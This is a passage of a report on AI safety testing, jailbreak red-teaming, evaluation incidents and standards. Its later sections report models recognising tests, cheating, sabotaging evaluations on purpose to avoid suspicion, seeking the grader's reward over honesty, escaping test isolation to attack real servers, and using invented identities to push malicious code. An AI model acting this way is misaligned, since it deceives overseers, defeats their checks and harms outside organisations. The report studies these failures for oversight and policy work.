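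Even this bound requires independent trials that represent real use, and published results don't always meet these conditions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report zero or near-zero results. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, so it reveals little about other tasks. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A "0%" reported without the number of trials gives no bound, and might be a rounded 0.4%. The audit covered one selected result per developer, so it can't show how common these practices are.

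Adversarial testers deliberately choose inputs that they expect to cause trouble, so their tests are not a representative sample. A failure is therefore good evidence of a flaw, but the absence of failures only shows that these testers found none with the time and methods they had, and attackers can try other methods after release.

The system must also behave the same way outside the test. If a model misbehaves less when it recognises a test, as in the experiments with o3 and o4-mini, extra trials of the same kind only measure its behaviour during tests more precisely. One remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use, as OpenAI does in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

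### Disasters too rare to test for

Aviation engineers met this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software is this reliable. For an observer with no other knowledge of a program, they calculate that after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is:

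t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. For an even chance that it will run a billion hours without failure, an observer must first have watched it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

AI developers can run 100,000 copies of a model at once and collect a billion hours of testing in a little over a year. But the copies would have to face the situations in which a catastrophe could happen, and no test can safely give a model real control of a power grid or an army to see whether it abuses that control.

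Most of the confidence therefore has to come from something other than testing. To expect about a million hours without failure after testing for only 1,000, an observer essentially has to expect it beforehand. A developer's track record doesn't help much either. If ten earlier products all met the standard and each new one has the same unknown chance of doing so, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the eleventh a chance of 11/12, or 92%. This is probably too high for AI, where each new model can do things that the previous ones couldn't.

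Finding and fixing faults also gets slower as testing continues. In data from a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. A repair, such as retraining a model after a failed test, can also introduce a new fault, so testers have to repeat some of their work.

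Combining several tests helps less than it seems to. In the first example, passing two independent tests would lower the chance of danger to 4.7%. If both tests miss the same dangerous systems and flag the same safe ones, the chance stays at 10%. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two red teams with similar training may well miss the same problems too.

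Testing each stage of a disaster separately looks more promising. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical bounds on the chance that an AI agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. For example, a dangerous task might have three stages, and testers might be able to start the agent at the beginning of each. If the agent fails all 300 attempts at each stage, its chance of completing any given stage is probably below 1%, and its chance of completing all three is probably below one in a million. This takes 900 trials instead of three million, although the confidence falls from about 95% to about 86%. The method works only if an agent that starts at stage three behaves like one that got there by itself.

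### Forecasting what the test didn't find

Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by estimating the probability that it produces a harmful answer, even if the model nearly always refuses. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

The extrapolation assumes that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by roughly the same proportion. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the worst of 10,000 queries has a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A tester could therefore predict harmful answers at 100,000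 queries without ever having seen one.

Forecasts for misuse that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. They also used the same kind of queries for the test and the deployment, whereas real attackers adapt.

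Newer methods look for rare behaviour more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. It combines techniques for steering a model with the statistics of rare events to estimate the probability of such answers from 5% of the usual number of samples. That is a twentyfold reduction, but a day's use can involve a million times as many queries as a test of a thousand.

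*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even OpenAI's simulated deployment loses precision when events are rare enough. Its own method made twelve models consume extreme amounts of computing resources and estimated how often this would happen with a reference set of prompts. Sampling realistic examples of rare behaviour is still difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) used very simple target behaviours, such as profanity or switching language, and found no method that was both efficient and faithful to the model's real behaviour.

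These methods could be very useful against misuse, where testers know what a harmful answer looks like. They are less useful against loss of control, because someone must first define the dangerous behaviour and be able to recognise it.

### Testing repeatedly before launch

Even weak tests can be useful if the developer can keep testing and choose when to launch. Bostrom models this with a system whose risk of causing human extinction could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The developer considers all seven levels equally likely, so the average risk is 50%.

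Safety work lowers the risk on a fixed schedule, and the developer runs a test each time the remaining risk has fallen by another 20%. The probability of failing a test equals the system's current risk. By the first test, the average risk has dropped to 40%. A pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The developer then decides whether to launch or keep working until the next test.

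Bostrom compares this with a developer who runs no tests and has to choose one delay for all seven cases. In the table, launch times count from the day the system exists. The risk falls by either 5% or 10% in an ordinary year, and much faster in the first 1.3 years.

| Years until system exists | Fall in an ordinary year | Launch without tests | Launch with tests | Risk without tests | Risk with tests |
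|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.30 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 1.30 years | 2.05 years | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.30 years | 1.09 years | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.30 years | 0.93 years | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% |

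The averages hide large differences between systems. In the first row, a system that started at 1% risk launches after 1.4 years on average and one that started at 99% launches after 8.9 years, whereas a fixed delay would hold both back for the same time.

Some of the reduction in risk in that row comes from waiting longer. On Bostrom's schedule, a fixed delay of 5.05 years would have lowered the risk from 22.9% to about 21.6% without any tests. Only the remaining percentage point comes from knowing which systems to hold back.

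In the second row, testing *raises* the risk at launch by 1.5 points, because good results lead the developer to launch two years earlier. Bostrom still counts this as an improvement because fewer people die waiting, but someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would disagree. Information can't be expected to harm a rational decision-maker who is free to ignore it, but it can increase the risk of extinction if the decision-maker has goals besides avoiding extinction.

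The gains are small, at most 3.6% of expected welfare. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are rare and insensitive. On the schedule in the first row, only three tests take place in the first two years. They can identify a terrible system but can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The model also leaves out that a failed test can show researchers what to fix, which may be a larger benefit.

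### Who acts on the result?

Bostrom's developer wants what is best for everyone alive, but a real company bears only part of the harm it causes. In the first example, suppose the developer receives all $1 billion of the benefits from a safe system but would suffer only a tenth of the $4 billion of harm from a dangerous one. After a failed test, it still expects to gain $160 million by deploying (0.4 × $1 billion − 0.6 × $400 million). A law that only requires the test would therefore not change the developer's decision.

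The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough to reach the social optimum, but that mandatory testing combined with liability for harm to others comes close when tests are cheap. In the example, a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $2 billion by deploying after a failed test, so it would hold the system back.

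The newest version of the paper, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), is less favourable to liability. Liability for actual damage produces the optimal outcome if the developer and society agree about the risk, but developers may be more optimistic than society. A developer that saw a 2% chance of danger before the test would raise its estimate to 11% after a failed test. Even with full liability, it would still expect to gain about $450 million by deploying.

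Liability also works badly when a company can't pay for all the damage. If the developer can lose at most $500 million, deploying after a failed test looks profitable again, by $100 million. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to sue or pay damages.

The 2026 paper instead recommends that a regulator first either permit a full release or limit the system to a group of test users. If it limits the release, it then uses the test results to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. In the model, this reaches the social optimum without the regulator needing to know what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues compare the testing stage with Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, although Anthropic chose that limit itself.

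"Optimum" here means the best outcome given the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator who misjudges the danger can still make the wrong decision. In the model, harm grows with the number of users and a small trial does little damage. This fits fraud or misinformation better than a loss of control, because a system that could escape human control might do so during the trial.

If a release can't be reversed, a trial with users has no value in the model, because there is no later decision for it to improve. The regulator can only permit or forbid the release based on what it already knows. For an irreversible catastrophe, the useful tests are therefore those that developers and regulators can run before anyone else uses the system.

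## What has adversarial testing of AI systems found and changed?

The British AISI has tested more than 30 of the most capable AI systems since late 2023, and it has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tried to break. AISI also records how long its experts need to do this, because a successful attack alone doesn't show whether a defence is strong or weak.

### How long do safeguards hold?

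A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Expert testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each system help with biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new attack. AISI didn't name either system, so outsiders can't check what the developers did about these flaws.

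The 2026 figures in the table come from *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by CNAS, a Washington think tank. AISI did all the testing except in January, when Anthropic reported results for its own redesigned filters.

| Date | System | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | First unnamed system | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| Six months later | Second unnamed system | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
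| January 2026 | Anthropic's new filters | Over 1,700 hours | Narrower jailbreaks only |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Under 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Hours | Jailbreak for a single exchange |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Days | Jailbreak extended to longer tasks |

These times don't rise steadily, partly because attacks improved along with defences. In February 2026, for example, AISI published an automated way of finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

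The 1,700 hours are also less impressive than they look, because they cover 198,000 attempts averaging about half a minute each, and many quick attempts are not equivalent to a day's work by a specialist. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with its strongest safeguards ever, but AISI got past them in a single exchange after hours of work. At the end of June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so it presumably considers AISI's jailbreak narrower.

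Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's red-teaming, the speaker says the team can get models to comply with some other kinds of request in about ten minutes. The latest models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours to break. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. According to AISI, the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the developer's effort.

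One company's models show some evidence of progress. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) counts the jailbreaks known to the security firm 0DIN that still worked on each new Anthropic model. There were 130 for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because the model went offline before 0DIN had finished testing it. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in showing that such flaws are common.

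### Flaws that developers repaired

Testing has succeeded most clearly when testers have reported flaws privately and developers have then fixed them, as happened with the flaws CAISI found in OpenAI's systems. CAISI and AISI have also tested Anthropic's filters. Anthropic reports that the government testers found weaknesses in early versions, which it patched. It says they also built a universal jailbreak that evaded the company's usual detection methods, and that it restructured its safeguards in response. The restructuring is probably more valuable than a patch because it may also stop similar attacks that nobody has tried yet.

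A much more public repair followed the launch of Fable 5. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its newest model as Fable 5, with strict filters, for the public and as Mythos 5, with fewer filters, for a small group of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days.

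Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the filter removed very little risk, because an attacker could have used one of those models instead. This is the company's own account, and CNAS described the severity of the flaw as contested while the model was still offline.

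### Releases that somebody held back

The Fable 5 suspension was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic had earlier limited access to Mythos voluntarily, and according to Fortune (2026) it released Fable to the public only later. AISI had tested an early version of Mythos and found significant improvement on multi-step simulated cyberattacks. A restricted release gives defenders some time to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers can use a model this strong.

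OpenAI delayed its Astra model and paused some other model work in August 2026 while it re-evaluated its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It did so because of an accident in July, when its models broke into another company's servers during a test. The delay apparently didn't prevent Astra from attacking outside targets in AISI's September simulations, at least with its protective filters off.

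### Findings that changed little

Sometimes the developer disputes that a reported flaw exists. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, so nobody could settle the dispute by appealing to a standard.

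Other flaws remain unfixed even though they are widely known. AISI found that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone can find. 0DIN's count also shows that old attacks can keep working from one model to the next. Flaws in models that anyone can download are nearly impossible to repair after release, because the developer can't recall the copies people already have.

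These cases can't be used to calculate how often testing leads to a fix, because developers are more likely to publicise flaws they have fixed than those they haven't, and government testers keep many of their findings confidential.

### Does more effort mean less harm?

The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours means jailbreaking takes about 40 times as long, but seven hours is still only a day's work for an expert. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its own team. The added time would stop a curious teenager, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. One successful attacker can also share the method, and others can then use it with almost no effort until the developer notices.

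Harm also depends on what the attacker gains. AISI's figures measure how long it took to make a model comply, but not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. Anthropic's draft scale rates jailbreaks by how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal this vulnerability before anyone knew about it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

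Downloadable models similarly limit what safeguards can achieve. Users can cheaply remove a downloaded model's trained refusals and turn off any filters around it. In 2026 AISI found that the best downloadable models were about as good at cybersecurity tasks as the leading closed models had been four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was mostly six to ten months. On these figures, if a closed model with perfect safeguards gained a dangerous ability in January, attackers could probably download a model with the same ability and no safeguards by August.

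The safeguards would then have delayed the misuse by four to seven months. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer", and it lowers the total harm only if defenders use it, for example to fix vulnerabilities that the new model can find. If closed models stay several months ahead of the ones attackers can freely use, defenders will always have better models, so the buffer may be more useful than a single delay. But if that gap keeps shrinking, even perfect safeguards on the closed models will delay misuse by less and less.

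### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test, as o3 and o4-mini sometimes did, might also do badly on purpose and so hide a dangerous ability. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for signs of this. It found no model that wrote in its reasoning about underperforming on purpose, although in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. The search could have missed a model that didn't write down its intention. AISI's methods for detecting deliberate underperformance were also less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task.

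METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including the parts Anthropic removed from the public version. It disagreed mainly about the alignment tests, which it thought might be less sensitive because the model could tell they were tests.

Models can also distort results by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. If testers don't notice the cheating, they may overestimate a model's hacking ability. Deliberate underperformance would lead them to underestimate it, so they can't correct for both by adjusting all scores in the same direction.

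### Models that learn to please the grader

In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of why a model might behave well in tests. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. These two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

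Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task whatever it took, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers used training instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

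Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to complete a programming task. The researchers tried this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
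|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So the late version was honest mostly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second experiment, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leaders. Its choices between users and OpenAI's leaders changed much less.

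The study tested unfinished versions of o3, so its percentages don't describe any released model. The evidence that the tendency grew was mixed on two of the four main programming tests. The researchers also checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but on three of four tests it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader.

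Newer models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had run with the same software. They also cite a case from Anthropic's published test results for Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

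Behaviour like this makes passing a test weaker evidence of safety. In the earlier example of a test that catches 60% of dangerous systems, a pass lowered the chance of danger from 20% to 10%. If half of the dangerous systems always evaded the test by behaving well whenever they detected signs of testing, a pass would lower the chance only to about 16%.

### When the tests themselves do harm

To find out what a model can do, testers often turn off its protective filters and ask it to attack a simulated target. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models had acted against real targets during such tests. Meta reported a similar incident.

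In a July test at OpenAI, models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and ran their own code on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Axios reports that OpenAI had missed warning signs in the weeks before. OpenAI's technical report (2026) lists changes including tighter network security, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, changes to alignment training and a central process for handling incidents.

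OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that models had broken into the systems of three organisations across six runs. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

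The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company's systems and continued the attack. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the package before the hosting site removed it. A newer research model stopped after it concluded that its target was real. A model's suspicion that it is in a test can therefore be dangerous, because the model may behave better than usual in a real test or treat real people and companies as part of an exercise.

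AISI also had an incident, in tests where it had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the activity and found no evidence of real-world harm. It has since tightened its control of internet access and added monitoring that can stop a test in progress.

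The rates in the two investigations differ widely. Anthropic found harmful activity in about one run in 23,500, a rate at which a test of 1,000 runs would most likely have shown nothing. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. AISI's task was unusually hard, and in some runs faulty instructions made it appear impossible within the rules. Neither figure measures how often the model would act this way in ordinary use.

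Anthropic's explanation of its incidents also changed. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, around the time of Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it acknowledged two alignment problems as well. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company named "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In September Anthropic added that it was still hard to identify the most worrying behaviour reliably before release.

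In addition to the damage to outside organisations, the testing disrupted Anthropic's own work. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests for a time and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Safer tests may also be less informative. A model with no internet access can do less damage, but the test is less realistic, so the model may recognise it more easily. Testers will probably have to accept some loss of realism, because a test that can harm strangers is one of the dangers they are trying to prevent.

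The European Commission responded by asking both companies for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests in October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission's AI Office had found the documents volunteered by the companies insufficient. The Office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

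Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies here, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Anthropic found its three incidents by searching its own records, then disclosed them. If the Commission fines it as a result, other companies may be less willing to search their own records and reveal what they find.

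## Do international standards reduce risk?

Standards provide agreed scales, tests and procedures, such as a scale for jailbreaks, which the industry lacked when Fable 5 launched. But a standard lowers risk only if it makes a company act differently in a way that matters for the danger in question.

### How a standard could help

A standard can spread good practice. If one company has learned how to reliably cut its test models off from the internet, others can copy the procedure without first having an accident of their own.

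A binding standard can also remove the advantage of skipping safety tests. Suppose thorough testing costs $50 million and delays a model by two months. A company that does this alone loses customers to rivals that don't. If every company has to test, each still pays the $50 million, but none falls behind the others. A voluntary standard can't do this, because the company most tempted to skip the tests still can.

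Standards can also make claims checkable. If a standard set the number of trials used to measure a reported failure rate and the time given to attackers, buyers and governments could compare models.

Governments can go further and forbid the release of any system that doesn't meet the standard. This affects the risk of catastrophe most directly, because a dangerous system stays in the laboratory until somebody repairs it. If the developer later releases the same system unrepaired, the rule has only delayed the risk.

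The fraction of total risk that a standard removes is roughly the share of the danger it addresses, times the share of companies that change something because of it, times the share of the addressed risk that the change removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cybersecurity standard addresses 20% of the danger, half of the companies do something new, and the new measures remove 30% of the risk they address. Total risk then falls by 3%, so a 5% probability of catastrophe becomes 4.85%.

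### How the benefit gets lost

It is easy to overestimate how much standards change what companies do. Many standards govern how a company manages its work, and a company can often comply by writing down what it already does, which costs money but doesn't reduce the risk.

Certification can also give false assurance. Suppose 20% of companies are careless, and auditors certify 90% of the careful companies and 80% of the careless ones, because nearly all of them can produce the right documents. About 18% of certified companies are then careless, so a buyer learns almost nothing from the certificate. A buyer who takes it as proof of safety may be worse off than one who never saw it.

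Requirements also go out of date, because a committee may need years to agree on a text while AI developers change their methods within months. A rule that names a particular test can oblige companies to keep running it long after models have learned to recognise it.

Strict rules in one country can push AI development to another. Suppose a standard lowers the risk of a system from 20% to 15%, but the system would carry a 25% risk if its development moved somewhere without rules. If the chance of a move is one in five, the standard still lowers the average risk to 17%, but if the chance is one in two, the average risk is 20%, the same as without the standard. International standards are less prone to this problem than national ones, provided the countries that adopt them also enforce them.

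### What exists at the end of 2026

A company's legal position is very different between rows of this table, though people often call everything in it "standards".

| Instrument | What it is | Does a company have to follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standard for managing AI | No, unless a customer or contract demands it |
| EN 304 223 | European standard for AI cybersecurity | No |
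| EN 18286 | European standard supporting the AI Act | No, but following it has legal advantages |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet legal duties for general-purpose models | No, but the duties themselves are binding |
| Company safety frameworks | Companies' own promises about dangerous models | Only where a law says so |
| California's SB 53 | State law on the largest developers | Yes |
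| Network of national AI institutes | Cooperation between government testers | It has no power over companies |

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects mistakes. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets them, but the certificate covers the management system, not the safety of any particular model. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Eighteen months later it discovered that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The certificate still has some value, because a good management system should help a company find such incidents in its own records, but it isn't evidence that the models are safe.

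In 2024, nine countries and the European Union agreed to have their government testers work together through a network of institutes. Members such as the British AISI compare methods and run joint tests. The network can't order a company to do anything, but it may help produce the measurement methods that binding rules will need.

### The late European standards

Standards have unusual legal weight under the EU's AI Act. If a company follows a harmonised standard (one the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal), the law presumes that the company meets the corresponding legal requirements. Before listing a standard, the Commission checks that it accurately reflects the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

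The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would then skip the formal vote on a draft if its public consultation went well, and leave any comments for the next version. This saves time, but a flaw that somebody has already pointed out can stay in the published standard until it is revised.

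CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of their standards for the EU AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management systems, in July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The others were still in development that month.

EN 18286 is a quality management standard that sets out how companies should organise the development, documentation and upkeep of high-risk AI systems. "High-risk" refers to uses such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, where errors can ruin people's lives. These harms are serious, but they fall short of human extinction or a permanent loss of control. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that "this standard changes everything", which probably overstates what a quality management standard can do.

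The EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models in a separate part, and the European Commission hasn't yet asked anyone to write standards for them. So three and a half years of work have produced one usable standard, which addresses a different danger from the one this spending is meant to prevent.

The lack of standards has also helped delay the law. An amendment that took effect on 27 July, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for the rest. The European Parliament's briefing lists the missing standards as one of the reasons. Companies could keep selling the systems while the protections were delayed.

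It matters who writes these standards, because the companies they affect have good reason to take part in the drafting. In November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### The code of practice

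For general-purpose models, the Commission points companies to a code of practice that it published in 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter have to give the EU's AI Office a framework describing how they manage severe risks. They can use the code to show that they comply with the law, but only a harmonised standard would give them a legal presumption that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in July 2025. It still has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties.

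Commitment 8 of the code covers who inside a company is responsible for severe risks. The company has to assign four jobs: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It also has to give the people in these jobs enough money, staff, information and computing power. In October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how companies should interpret this commitment, with a detailed checklist for assigning the four jobs.

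With a checklist like this one, outsiders can check whether a company has assigned responsibility, because either a named person has the authority and the budget or nobody does. It is much harder to check whether the company's estimate of the risk is right.

California's SB 53 also relies on company frameworks. It requires the largest developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about $1 million every ten minutes. The law may still influence behaviour through publicity, and its influence may extend far beyond California because a company that has written a framework for one state will probably use it everywhere. But the law also gives companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer commitments, which are harder to violate.

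### What do the companies promise?

At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

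They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion:

| Area | Median company | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (what the company does about risks) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 28% |
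| Overall | 18% | 51% |

A standard could help quickly in governance, where companies could improve a lot by copying one another. For example, only Anthropic documents anything like an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve frameworks score zero on internal audit. A standard could do less for risk analysis, because no company does it well and there is little good practice to spread. Copying one another would raise even the median company's score only to 28%.

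The frameworks are also weak on the dangers that matter most here. For loss of control, most companies describe open research questions instead of protective measures. Most score close to zero on looking for unknown risks, and none scores above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most use phrases like "may consider" for important actions such as pausing development, so outsiders can't predict what the companies will do.

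Several companies judge the risk of their models by comparing them with what competitors have already released. Under this approach, small increases in risk can compound. If the rule lets each new model raise the existing risk by 10%, five releases can raise it by 61% without any company breaking its rule. Some companies have also weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why.

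The percentages rate companies' written commitments, so a score of 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic has dealt with 34% of the risk. A company may do more or less than its framework promises, and deciding whether a commitment is present in the text is partly a matter of judgement. Another reason for caution is that Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which campaigns for better risk management and helped to develop the benchmark they used.

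No study appears to have measured whether an AI standard, code or framework has reduced harm. It is too early to do so for the European standard, because the duties it supports don't apply until December 2027.

### What inspections do in workplaces

Other industries have better evidence. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected businesses in dangerous industries in California with 409 similar businesses that had no random inspection. After an inspection, injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (about 8% to 51%). Inspected businesses didn't do detectably worse in jobs, sales or survival.

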